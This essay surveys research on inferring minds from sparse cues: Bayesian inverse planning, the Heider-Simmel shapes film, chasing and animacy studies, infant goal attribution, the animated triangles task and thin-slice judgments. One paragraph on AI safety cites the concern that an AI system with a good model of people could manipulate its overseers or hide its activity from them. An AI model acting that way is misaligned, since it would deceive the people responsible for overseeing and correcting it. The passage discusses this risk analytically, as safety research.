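# Reading other minds from sparse cues, and whether it depends on being built alike

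## What it means to read a mind from few cues, and why resemblance might matter

Mindreading is the attribution of mental states, such as goals, beliefs and emotions, to another being. Psychologists usually call it theory of mind or mentalising, but Otterski uses the plainer word in *Mindreading* because it is neutral between theories of how people do it. People judge at once whether a stranger on icy ground shoved or slipped, or whether a face shows a smile or a sneer, on evidence that would not settle the question. They also attribute mental states to two triangles moving on a screen, and to people they see only in a few seconds of silent video or know only from one choice in a game. One proposed explanation is that the observer resembles the observed in body, emotions and much of their way of thinking, and so already knows most of the answer. If only resemblance could supply that knowledge,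 an artificial intelligence (AI) without it could not match people on equally little evidence.

A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs back. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with this scene and gives three possible explanations. She may be taking an erratic route to her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next one. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), gives three others: she realised she was going the wrong way, remembered something she had left behind, or saw someone she wanted to avoid. The list could be extended indefinitely, since she could also have heard a child call or be running for a bet.

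A film of the street would look the same whichever reading was correct, because each reading pairs something the woman wants with something she believes, and many such pairs lead to the same movement. The 2009 paper calls the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer, and compares it to vision, where we have to recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. Yet most onlookers would form an opinion about the woman within a second or two.

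### Bayes' rule and the need for a prior

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability about how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. In words: the probability of an explanation after the evidence is proportional to how probable the explanation made that evidence, multiplied by how probable the explanation was beforehand. Baker and colleagues write it for goals:

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

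The upright bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, what the observer considers likely before seeing the evidence. The term before it is the likelihood, the chance that someone with that goal would act that way.

Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose that six in ten people who spot someone they want to avoid would turn and run, as would three in ten who remember something they left behind. An observer who sees a person turn and run, but has no idea how common either event is, would favour avoidance by two to one. But if people on an ordinary street remember forgotten things ten times as often as they spot someone they want to avoid, the two ratios together favour forgetting by five to one.

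The woman might then duck into a doorway and peer out. If that is a hundred times more likely in someone hiding than in someone fetching a phone, the odds rise to twenty to one for avoidance, and observers who began with rather different priors would end up agreeing. Cues are sparse when no observation favors one explanation this strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* attributes to Rudolf Carnap a form of the theorem in which evidence multiplies an explanation's prior probability by a factor that measures how well the explanation predicts the evidence. When a dozen explanations predict a turn and a run about equally well, every factor is close to one, and the probabilities barely change. A flat prior, spread evenly over the dozen, would leave them all about equally likely, so the observer needs a strong prior, one with most of its weight on a few explanations,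 to reach an answer.

People do seem to trade the two off in this way, relying on the prior when evidence is thin and less on it as evidence builds up. In an experiment in the earlier paper, Baker and colleagues told sixteen observers that a mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path to a piece of cheese, then showed them animations of its runs. In one series of four runs, the mouse took such a path. In the other, it kept going first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The first run was the same in both series, and after it observers expected a direct route next time. With each further detour, they grew more confident that the mouse would pass through the spot again.

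The likelihood also depends on background knowledge. To judge how probable it is that a frightened woman runs, an observer has to know something about frightened people, which can't be learned by watching this woman alone. So an observer needs to know both which wants and beliefs are common and how people who have them behave, and resemblance might be a source of either kind of knowledge.

### Agreement, accuracy and efficiency

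A hundred onlookers can agree that the woman forgot something, but they are accurate only if she did. Much of the research on mindreading has measured agreement and reported it as accuracy.

In the widely used Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at 36 photographs of the eye region of a face and pick one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. According to *Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?*, the developers chose the correct answers by asking eight judges, at least five of whom had to pick the same word, and then by consensus in a large sample. They did not use what the person in the photograph actually felt. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, argue that most tests have this defect. The characters in them are often fictional and have no mental states, so an "accurate" answer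 is only a typical one.

In the best-known test in the field, Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the ball to her own box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. By convention, the correct answer is the basket, but Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, point out that a very suspicious Sally might go straight to Anne's box. The convention does little harm when testing whether a child can grasp a false belief at all, but it matters a good deal when testing how well people read particular minds, because different minds produce different thoughts in the same situation.

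To measure accuracy, a researcher needs facts about the person observed. Long and colleagues filmed eight people in mock job interviews. Halfway through and at the end, the interviewees privately reported their thoughts on sliding scales, including how well they thought they were doing. Viewers of the films then guessed those ratings on the same scales. The ratings are an imperfect standard because people can misjudge or misreport their own minds, but they do not depend on what the viewers agree on.

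Agreement between observers is still some evidence of accuracy. Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human (2021), in *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments*, treat it as necessary for a group's accuracy but not sufficient, since everyone may rely on the same misleading cue. They pooled 497,780 judgments of 3,847 people, made from photographs of faces or in face-to-face meetings, and found higher accuracy where agreement was higher. Agreement was mostly slight. In the average study, differences between the people judged accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in the judgments, and the rest came from differences between observers, from how particular observers judged particular people, and from noise. The judgments were also of lasting attributes such as extraversion or political affiliation, so the findings may not apply to judgments of passing thoughts.

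In Kenny's model of how people perceive one another, observers' accuracy can also rise as they get to know someone while their agreement with each other stays the same. And accuracy that is better than chance can still be poor. In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) combined studies of whether people can tell from a face who is trustworthy. Across faces, the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy was 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. They thought this level of accuracy was unlikely to be of practical use.

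Efficiency is how much an observer infers per cue. If one observer needs ten seconds of video to reach an accuracy that another reaches only with a month of diaries, they are equally accurate, but the first is far more efficient. Strong priors make this possible. Baker and colleagues remark that earlier computer methods for inferring goals, which lacked prior knowledge such as the assumption that agents act rationally, needed many observations to perform well. The same priors can mislead observers in unusual cases. An observer who puts the odds at ten to one that a woman who turns and runs has forgotten something will be right about most such women, but will quickly reach the wrong conclusion about one who is in danger. Observers who share that prior will all make the same mistake about her, so their agreement will be high even though they are wrong.

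### What observer and observed have in common

Shared architecture means the features that two beings have in common because they are built alike. It has at least three layers, each with a different role.

The first kind of resemblance is in body and movement. Someone with legs knows that running is tiring, that people in street clothes seldom do it without a reason, and that a sharp turn at speed is awkward. This knowledge of how hard actions are belongs in the likelihood, because a hard movement is better evidence of a pressing goal than an easy one.

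Emotions and drives bear more on the prior. An observer who can be afraid, ashamed or frantic about a missing child has some idea of which wants are common in a street and which are urgent enough to make a person run. A creature that had only ever wanted sunlight would have to consider whether the woman was running to reach sunlight.

The third layer is planning and reasoning. People expect one another to pursue their goals in roughly efficient ways, given their beliefs. This expectation is the core of inverse planning, the formal model of how observers infer goals from actions. Planning and reasoning is the most abstract layer. A being with no legs and no fear could still plan, so sharing this layer does not require sharing the other two.

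Culture is learned, so it is not a fourth layer, though it is easy to mistake for one. To infer that the woman has just posted a letter, an observer has to know about letters and postboxes, and nobody knows about those just by having a human body. A visitor from a society without a postal service could match her in physique, temperament and intellect and never think of it. Culture may even affect how people come to understand minds. Conway and colleagues cite studies in which children in Iran and China tended to grasp that seeing leads to knowing before they grasped that people can hold different beliefs, while children in Australia and the United States tended to learn these in the opposite order. They think teaching is a likely reason. The difference in order suggests that some of what looks like innate insight into other minds is learned, though it does not show that teaching supplies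 the concepts themselves. A learner of another kind might also be able to pick up what people learn from stories, talk and correction.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument from resemblance contains three claims:

1. Strong priors explain why people can infer so much from so little (the efficiency claim).
2. People have those priors because they resemble one another (the resemblance claim).
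3. Nothing but resemblance could supply such priors (the necessity claim).

The efficiency claim is close to a consequence of Bayes' rule. If the cues leave many explanations open and observers still pick the right one more often than chance, the observers must be adding information of their own. To reject the claim, one would have to argue that the cues carry more information than they seem to. Otterski notes that some researchers hold that people perceive certain emotions and intentions directly.

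The resemblance claim is a causal explanation about one species, humans. It could be true because people use their own minds as models of others, as simulation theory and Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of empathic inference both hold, or because evolution gave everyone similar expectations about human beings. The explanation is probably incomplete. Long and colleagues give the example of someone lying in the dark when the room suddenly turns cold. A superstitious person may think of a ghost and a sceptic of an open window, so an observer who consults only their own reaction will get one of the two wrong. In their experiment, viewers who judged the personalities of the people on film more accurately were also better at judging their thoughts, and viewers who better understood which traits go together in the population were better at judging personalities. This evidence is only suggestive, because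 the results are correlational and come from 55 viewers, mostly of student age. Still, part of the useful prior seems to be knowledge of how people differ, which is hard to get from resemblance.

Even if both claims are entirely true, the necessity claim does not follow from them, because it is about every possible observer and they are only about human ones. In Bayes' rule, a prior has the same effect on the answer whether the observer inherited it, learned it or read it in a book. People also need strong priors to understand things other than minds. *How to grow a mind* describes the same leap beyond the data when people learn concepts, acquire language and grasp causal relations. People can understand how billiard balls collide without being like them. Likewise, a beekeeper need not be like a bee to tell from a few signs at the hive that a colony is about to swarm.

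In experiments published in 2009, Baker and colleagues told viewers that dots moving through a maze were members of an intelligent alien species, and asked what each one was after. A program with no body or drives came close to the viewers' judgments using a few explicit assumptions: movement takes effort, agents tend to take the easier route to a goal, and they sometimes slip. Baker and colleagues add that the result is consistent with viewers either applying a theory of rational action or running their own planning in reverse, so it isn't evidence against the resemblance claim. But it does show that, for a simple task, the necessary prior can be a short list of written assumptions.

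A defender of the necessity claim can fairly reply that human beings wrote the list and knew what to put in it because they are people, so the resemblance came in through the programmers. Reading behavior in a maze is also very different from reading grief or embarrassment. To get from the first two claims to the third, the defender needs the further premise that nothing without the shared architecture could write down the relevant knowledge or learn it by watching. That premise may hold for some layers but not others. A weaker thesis is that resemblance is merely the easiest source of this knowledge. On that view, an unlike observer could have priors as good as a person's but would have to acquire them beforehand, through data or thought. Once it had them, it would look just as efficient as a person.

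The answer matters for AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more work on AI systems that don't model people, partly because a good psychological model would make it easier for a system to manipulate its overseers or hide its activity from them. They expect training in computer-generated worlds to be much less likely to produce such a model than training on human text and video. If the necessity claim is true, a system that neither resembles people nor has data about them will remain a poor judge of them. If it is false, the protection gained by withholding that data depends on how much the system can infer from the information about people that still reaches it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

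## How people see goals and intentions in moving shapes

People need very little to see a mind at work. The best-known demonstration is a silent film of about two and a half minutes, which Heider and Simmel (1944) describe in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They placed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, on a lit glass plate and photographed them repeatedly, moving them slightly between shots. The only other shape in the film is a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

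In Heider and Simmel's film, a large triangle goes into a rectangle and shuts the door. A small triangle and a disc arrive. The large triangle comes out and hits the small one repeatedly, driving it back, while the disc goes inside. The large triangle follows the disc in and moves suddenly at it several times, and each time the disc shifts to another corner. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the two of them shut the door and circle round each other. Eventually the large triangle comes out and follows them twice round the rectangle. After they leave the screen, it breaks the rectangle's walls by hitting them. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because they thought a purely geometrical one would be too hard to follow.

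Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. The 34 women in the first group were told only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 wrote about living beings, usually people, though two women saw birds. Nineteen of the 34 told a connected story. Later summaries tend to overstate this result. In *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, for example, Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024) write as if all but one of the women had told a connected story about human actions and feelings.

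All 33 agreed on a few events: the triangles fought, the large one was stuck inside and trying to get out, and it later chased the other two. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 viewers to treat the movements as the actions of people and answer ten questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words like "aggressive" or "bully", and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house for protection or out of fear. They agreed less about the plot. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late. Some of the agreement in this group came from the questions, which included "Why did the two triangles fight?", but the first group had reported a fight without being asked about one.

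The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied widely. One was about a man's struggle with Fate, another about a prisoner and the people sent to kill him, and another about parents quarrelling over a child. Most of the agreement found in the other groups was gone, so it must have depended a good deal on how the film-makers had arranged the scenes.

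Heider and Simmel also noticed how much viewers had to add to what the film showed. When one shape follows another in the same direction, the one behind may be chasing or the one in front may be leading. In the forward film, nearly everyone saw the large triangle chase the pair. In the reversed film, the triangle is in front, and of the nine viewers who clearly said which side was responsible, four had the pair chasing it and five had it leading them. Their choice matched the character they had given the triangle. A triangle seen as a coward was running away, while one seen as a good businessman was showing the others his house. Heider and Simmel compare this to seeing two animals run in file through high grass. Because of what people already know about dogs and rabbits, they see a chase when a dog is behind a rabbit, but when a small rabbit is behind a big one, they see the small one following.

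### Replications on a screen and in virtual reality

Marañes and colleagues rebuilt the film and showed it to 27 people on an ordinary screen and 26 in a virtual-reality headset. Everyone watched it twice, first without instructions and then after being encouraged to imagine the shapes as humans. On the first viewing, about half of the statements people wrote (55 per cent in the screen group and 47 per cent in the headset group) described nothing social, such as a remark that the figures were spinning around. On the second viewing, that share fell to about a quarter. This suggests that people do see characters unprompted, but that much of the human drama they describe appears only after they are encouraged to imagine the shapes as humans.

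The headset mainly affected emotional language. Between the first and second viewings, the share of relevant statements with emotional terms rose from 23 to 40 per cent in the headset group, but only from 28 to 31 per cent in the screen group. Both groups saw the characters in much the same way, with the large triangle as the strongest and least nice and the disc as the weakest. They differed on one point from the audience whose ratings Greenberg and Strickland had collected about fifty years before. That audience rated the small triangle the nicest figure, while the 2024 viewers preferred the disc. Marañes and colleagues suggest that people once admired the small triangle for defending the disc and now prefer whoever stays out of the fight. That is a guess, and the two samples could differ in many other ways. If it is right, some of what viewers bring to the film is learned and changes over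 time.

A finding based on one film might be due to that film's peculiarities, and *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many researchers were still using the original 75 years later. Others have drawn or programmed new animations, many of them far simpler, to find out which movements matter.

### Which movements make a shape look alive

One cue is movement that starts by itself. Whenever a shape and the door moved together, Heider and Simmel's viewers saw the shape moving the door and never the reverse, although nothing in the contact shows which is pushing. Heider and Simmel thought this was because the shapes move on their own elsewhere in the film and the door never does. They expected that if the door had moved freely and the triangle had never moved alone, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle.

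Tremoulet and Feldman (2000), in *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object*, reduced the display to one dot in an empty field. The dot changed speed and direction once, at the same moment, and viewers rated how alive it looked. The ratings rose with the size of either change. A dot that speeds up or turns with nothing near it appears to have its own source of energy. A small rectangle also looked more alive when its long axis stayed in line with its path, so people seem to treat facing the direction of travel as a sign of life.

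If that is the reason, a visible outside cause should weaken the impression, and it does. In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) added objects to a display of a moving dot. The same movement looked less alive when a collision could have caused it, while other surroundings strengthened the impression. The more viewers thought the dot was acting on purpose, the more alive they rated it. Tremoulet and Feldman conclude that seeing something as alive involves, and may require, crediting it with some minimal mental capacity.

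When more than one shape is on the screen, people can also use pursuit as a cue. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, hid a chase among identical moving discs. One disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". The experimenters varied the "chasing subtlety", which is the largest angle by which the wolf could stray to either side of a straight line to the sheep. At 0 degrees the wolf heads straight for the sheep, at 30 degrees it can head anywhere within a 60-degree wedge, and beyond 90 degrees it sometimes moves away from the sheep. People found the chase harder to detect as the angle grew, even at angles where the wolf was still steadily closing in. People were better at escaping the wolf when the shapes were darts that pointed where they were going.

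*Chasing vs. Stalking* tested what can hide a pursuit. Participants steered a "sheep" and had to avoid a "wolf" that looked like all the other shapes. The wolf repeatedly interrupted its chase by stopping, jiggling on the spot or moving at random. Only random movement did much to hide the chase, and only when it came in long stretches.

The same cues can make people see a chase when nothing is being chased. In *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010), Gao, McCarthy and Scholl filled the screen with darts that moved at random but always pointed at a disc the participant was steering, so that they seemed to be hunting it. Participants had to avoid both the darts and a "wolf", a shape that really was chasing the disc. They did much worse than when the darts pointed in another direction, although the darts moved at random in both cases. Participants could not ignore which way the darts pointed, even though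 doing so would have helped them.

Detecting intentions can still take effort. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, people took longer to find a chase among distractors when there were more shapes. Each additional shape added about twice as much time as in a search for two objects of the same colour. So people don't notice a chase in a crowded display as readily as they notice a red dot among green ones. An impression can take effort to find and still be hard to dismiss. Nguyen and van Buren (2025), in *Good intentions*, propose that people have such impressions because they make movement simpler to predict. For example, predicting that a dart will keep turning to face a moving disc is simpler than extrapolating its angular acceleration. In ten experiments, viewers preferred displays in which a shape kept facing or lining up with a disc to closely matched ones in which it did not,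 and ten more experiments on implicit associations gave the same result. Nguyen and van Buren take the preference as a sign that the brain handles such displays easily. This evidence is indirect, because they measured liking and not how well anyone predicted the movement.

Observers also differ in how direct a pursuit must be before they see it as a chase. For *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) generated six-second animations of two dots at seven levels of chase directness. They told participants that the dots traced the movements of children in a public park, and asked them to rate whether one was chasing the other or the two were moving independently. For about nine in ten people, an S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. They saw little chasing at the low levels, then a great deal once the pursuit passed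 some degree of directness. In another task the dots wandered and then charged at each other, and the faster they charged, the more the encounter looked like fighting instead of playing. The shape of the curve varied from person to person, remained stable when participants returned a month or two later, and was related to their social and emotional traits.

### What infants see

Varrier and colleagues note that people across cultures see chases and fights in moving shapes, and they think this suggests a biological origin. If so, the tendency should appear early in life. Infants can't describe a film, so researchers usually measure how long they look at it, assuming that infants look longer at what they did not expect.

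Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, even though the jump was familiar. A control group that had first watched the circle jump with the barrier out of the way, so that the jump served no purpose, showed no such difference. One-year-olds seem to expect even a circle to take an efficient route to its goal, given the obstacles.

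In *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach*, Woodward (1998) showed infants of six and nine months a hand reaching for one of two toys until they lost interest, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy, so they had apparently registered which toy the hand was reaching for. They did not show this pattern when a rod replaced the hand.

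Woodward's infants seem to have attributed goals only to something human, which fits the idea that understanding starts from beings like oneself, but Gergely's infants attributed a goal to a circle. The difference might be due to the infants' ages or to the cues, since Gergely's circle moved by itself and adapted its path to the obstacle, while Woodward's rod did neither. If the cues explain it, infants can attribute goals to things without bodies like theirs, and their expectation is about efficient action in general. It would still be unclear whether they have this expectation because they plan actions themselves.

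Other researchers have asked whether infants also prefer some shapes to others because of how they act. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that struggled to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the experimenters offered them both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. In *Implicit judgement of geometric agents*, Kenward et al. (2019) describe a related finding that infants preferred the victim of an aggressive shape to the aggressor and even to a neutral bystander. Kenward et al. thought such studies had established that infants evaluate the goals of shapes as well as recognising them.

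A much larger study has since cast doubt on the preference for helpers. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, describe repeating the hill experiment on video in 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis covered 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw the struggling climber, 49 per cent chose the helper. The others saw the same pushes applied to an object with no goal, and 56 per cent of them chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Video might hold infants' attention less well than live puppets, but the original samples were as small as 12 and 16, so the simpler conclusion is that the preference is weak or absent at this age. The evidence that infants recognise goals is stronger. To prefer a helper, an infant must both understand what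 the climber wants and care about who assisted it, so a failure to choose the helper does not show that the infant missed the goal.

### The animated triangles task

With older children and adults, researchers often want a score for each person. The most widely used test based on moving shapes is the animated triangles task, which Abell, Happé and Frith introduced in 2000. Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues (2022), in *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task*, gave it to 1,546 Danish adolescents. The task has 12 silent clips, each 34 to 45 seconds long, showing a big red triangle and a small blue one. In four random clips, the triangles do not interact. In four goal-directed clips, they interact physically, for example when one chases the other. In four mental-state clips, one triangle tries to influence what the other thinks or feels, for example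 by coaxing it.

The viewer says what is happening, and trained raters give each description two scores. Intentionality runs from 0 to 5:

- 0: movement without purpose ("they just move around")
- 1: deliberate action by one triangle alone
- 2: deliberate action with the other triangle
- 3: a response to what the other triangle does
- 4: a response to what the other triangle thinks or feels
- 5: an attempt to change what the other triangle thinks or feels ("the big triangle tries to persuade the small triangle")

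For a random clip, the right score is 0 or 1, and a higher score counts as seeing minds where the designers put none. Appropriateness, scored from 0 to 3, measures how well the description fits the plot the designers intended. In a later multiple-choice version, viewers sort each clip into one of the three types. After the mental-state clips, they also pick how each triangle feels from five options.

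Andersen and colleagues used both versions with the same adolescents. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest value among the four clips of each type.

| Type of clip | Viewers who chose the designers' category | Descriptions at the matching intentionality level |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85–98% | 78–97% |
| Goal-directed | 32–89% | 87–97% |
| Mental-state | 73–97% | 33–60% |

Hardly anyone saw a mental interaction in the random clips, so viewers over-attribute minds only when the shapes move in the right way. Most of the adolescents put the mental-state clips in the right category, but they often described what the triangles did rather than what they thought. Someone may well see a triangle as coaxing and say only that it keeps going back to the door, so the score for spoken descriptions depends partly on how people choose to talk. Scores on the two versions of the test were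 only weakly related, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.20 on the mental-state clips, and Andersen and colleagues doubt that either version can identify adolescents in the general population who have trouble with mindreading.

The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the label chosen by the people who made the animations. Sixty-seven per cent of the adolescents classed one goal-directed clip as mental and were marked wrong, but Andersen and colleagues themselves suspect that the clip shows more intention than it should. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reports a study in which non-autistic viewers, too, differed over which of these animations seemed social. Varrier and colleagues avoid relying on such labels by treating each participant's report as the truth for that participant. This works for studying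 how perception varies, but it can't measure accuracy.

### What viewers go by when they group the clips

Researchers can also drop the fixed categories and let viewers decide which clips belong together. In *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, Yun and Lu (2025) used 27 clips from a game of charades in which people had acted out words such as "hug", "flirt" and "herd" by moving two triangles on a touchscreen. Seventy students saw the clips three at a time and picked the odd one out. Yun and Lu used these choices to calculate how similar each pair of clips seemed. They then tested what predicted this similarity, using software that turns text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar values.

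Basic features of the movement, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between the triangles, correlated with the students' judgments at 0.34. The words the performers had acted out had the weakest correlation, at 0.14. Descriptions by another 39 viewers correlated about as well as the movement features when Yun and Lu used whole sentences (0.35), and better when they kept only the verbs (0.41). Adding adjectives made no real difference. Viewers seem to sort the clips mainly by what the triangles do to each other, and a triangle's mood or character adds little. The comparison with the performers' words is a little unfair, since it sets one word per clip, processed with different software, against the pooled descriptions of 39 people. Even the best measure was far below the ceiling of 0.81 that Yun and Lu estimated from the consistency of the students' judgments. The verbs and the movement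 features each explained part of the judgments that the other did not, so viewers appear to use both the look of the motion and its meaning.

### Why the film cannot measure accuracy

Heider and Simmel wanted to know how interpretations depend on what is on the screen, and they made clear that they were not testing whether anyone was correct. The cardboard triangle, like the fictional characters in other tests, had no mental states for viewers to be right about. The viewers' answers are evidence that they shared strong expectations about how people behave and readily applied them to things that have no minds. When Marañes and colleagues write that their two groups understood the plot with the same "accuracy", they mean that both groups gave about half the answers on a scoring key.

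Varrier and colleagues also asked which dot was chasing the other, and they could mark the answers right or wrong because they had programmed the chase. But they could check the answers only against a rule of movement, not against an intention. A test of mindreading needs shapes moved by someone whose intention is known.

The charades clips come closer, since each performer had a particular word to convey. When Yun and Lu asked 114 students to choose the best of the 27 words for each clip, most clips drew several different words. Counting only exact matches would be too harsh, because the list includes similar words such as "follow", "accompany" and "lead". Still, viewers often did not recognise what the performer meant, even though they would probably all have agreed that the triangles were acting with some purpose. Even here, we know only what the performer was trying to portray, and a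 person who makes a triangle flirt need not feel flirtatious. *Interaction Takes Two* similarly had autistic and non-autistic adults move the two triangles by hand, so the researchers could check viewers' interpretations against what each mover had set out to show.

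## What people can judge from a few seconds of behaviour

A film of real people gives researchers something that a film of triangles can't: facts against which to check the viewers' answers. Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, combined studies in which viewers saw or heard someone for no more than five minutes. Such a study usually has four steps:

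1. Film people doing something ordinary, such as teaching a class or talking to a patient.
2. Cut one or more short clips of each person, often without the sound.
3. Ask strangers to rate the people in the clips, for example on warmth or confidence, and average the ratings each person receives.
4. Correlate those averages with a criterion, which is an outside measure that the strangers never saw, such as a supervisor's opinion of the person.

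### Thirty silent seconds of teaching

In the best-known example, *Half a Minute* (1993), Ambady and Rosenthal used films of 13 graduate students teaching classes at a private university. They took three silent ten-second clips of each teacher, from near the start, the middle and near the end of a class. Nine undergraduates rated every clip on 15 qualities, including how warm, active and confident the teacher seemed. Teachers' average ratings across all 15 qualities correlated at 0.76 with the ratings their own students gave them at the end of the semester. Good looks explained little of this, since the correlation fell only to 0.74 when Ambady and Rosenthal held physical attractiveness constant.

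They repeated the study with 13 high school teachers, using the principal's opinion as the criterion, and got a correlation of 0.68. When they trimmed the clips to five seconds, the correlations were 0.44 for the university teachers and 0.47 for the school teachers. With two-second clips, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31.

People probably don't judge university teachers better from two seconds than from five, since such small groups can be expected to produce scattered results. With 13 teachers, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.92. The teaching centre that supplied the university films had also picked teachers with a wide range of student ratings, which tends to raise a correlation. But the basic effect does not seem to be due to chance. Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal filmed professors in 67 courses and found that ratings of nine-second clips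 could predict the students' evaluations (*Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*).

The 0.76 correlation is also based on the average ratings of nine judges. Individual judges agreed only modestly with one another, and averaging cancels out much of their error. The reliabilities that Ambady and Rosenthal report imply an expected correlation of about 0.5 for a single judge.

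### How good is a correlation of 0.39?

The 1992 meta-analysis drew 38 independent results from 44 studies. The average correlation between strangers' judgments and the criterion was 0.39, and half of the results fell between 0.22 and 0.52. Ambady and Rosenthal translate the average into nearly 70 per cent correct classifications, a figure that fits a yes-or-no question where half the people belong in each class. Their comparison with 30 per cent for judges who see no clip is misleading, because random guessing would be right half the time.

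The rate is lower for qualities that vary by degree, such as teaching ability. Suppose strangers rate two teachers picked at random. If such ratings and the teachers' scores on the criterion both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 means that the teacher rated higher also scores higher about 63 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.76 would raise that to about 77 per cent, and the single judge's correlation of 0.5 would make it about 67 per cent.

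Much longer assessments did no better. Ambady and Rosenthal looked at classic attempts to predict job performance from interviews and batteries of psychological tests, and found average correlations of 0.26 for American wartime intelligence officers and about 0.31 for trainee psychiatrists. I think this reflects the weakness of the long assessments as much as the power of the short ones.

The most quoted finding of the meta-analysis is that longer clips did not improve accuracy. The average correlation was 0.33 for clips of up to half a minute and 0.45 for those of four to five minutes, with no reliable trend. But this comparison is between studies that asked different questions about different people, and only four results came from the longest clips. A better test is to cut the same film to several lengths. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*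 did this for six coded behaviours in five-minute films. One-minute slices predicted other facts about the people somewhat less well than the whole film did, but two-minute slices did nearly as well as the whole film for five of the six behaviours. A review, *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, concludes that results depend on what is being measured and predicted, and that little is known about how clip length affects the accuracy of viewers' judgments. A short clip can therefore carry much of the useful information, but it is unproven that extra time adds nothing.

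### Which qualities show, and who decides the right answer

The nine judges of the university teachers agreed most on which teachers were active and enthusiastic, and least on which were honest, accepting or attentive. This makes sense, because a silent film shows movement and gesture, but honesty mostly shows when a person could gain by lying. Enthusiasm also predicted the students' evaluations far better than honesty did (0.76 against 0.32).

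Viewers can also fill gaps with stereotypes, which are prior beliefs about kinds of people. Ambady and Rosenthal suggest two ways stereotypes could make strangers' judgements accurate. A stereotype may be partly true to begin with, or people may come to fit it. For example, if everyone expects good-looking people to be socially skilled and treats them accordingly, they may become more confident and skilled.

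Students who rate a teacher have spent a semester watching the same manner that the strangers saw for 30 seconds. If students reward an energetic manner, strangers can predict their ratings without detecting how well the person teaches. In 1993, Ambady and Rosenthal defended student ratings partly on the ground that they correlate with how much students learn. *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) weakened that defence. It re-examined studies of courses taught in many parallel sections and found no significant relationship between a teacher's ratings and the students' learning. The strangers did predict how students would rate their teachers, but that is different from predicting good teaching.

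Studies can test this objection by using criteria that are not anyone's opinion. Some studies in the meta-analysis did so, most often by having people lie or tell the truth on instruction. The average correlation was 0.31 for those studies, 0.41 for clinical outcomes and 0.47 for the remaining social outcomes. We would expect this order if the objection were right, but the differences were not reliable. The comparison is also harder to interpret because liars try to hide the answer and teachers do not.

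### A dozen moving dots

Studies of bodily movement have firmer criteria for accuracy, because the researcher knows who was moving and what they were doing. For *Visual Perception of Biological Motion and a Model for Its Analysis*, Johansson (1973) attached bright markers to the main joints of an actor in dark clothes and filmed the actor so that only ten or twelve dots were visible, a technique now called a point-light display. Viewers saw a meaningless cluster of dots while the actor kept still, but immediately saw a person once the actor walked. Johansson later found that a fifth of a second of film was enough for viewers to recognise a person.

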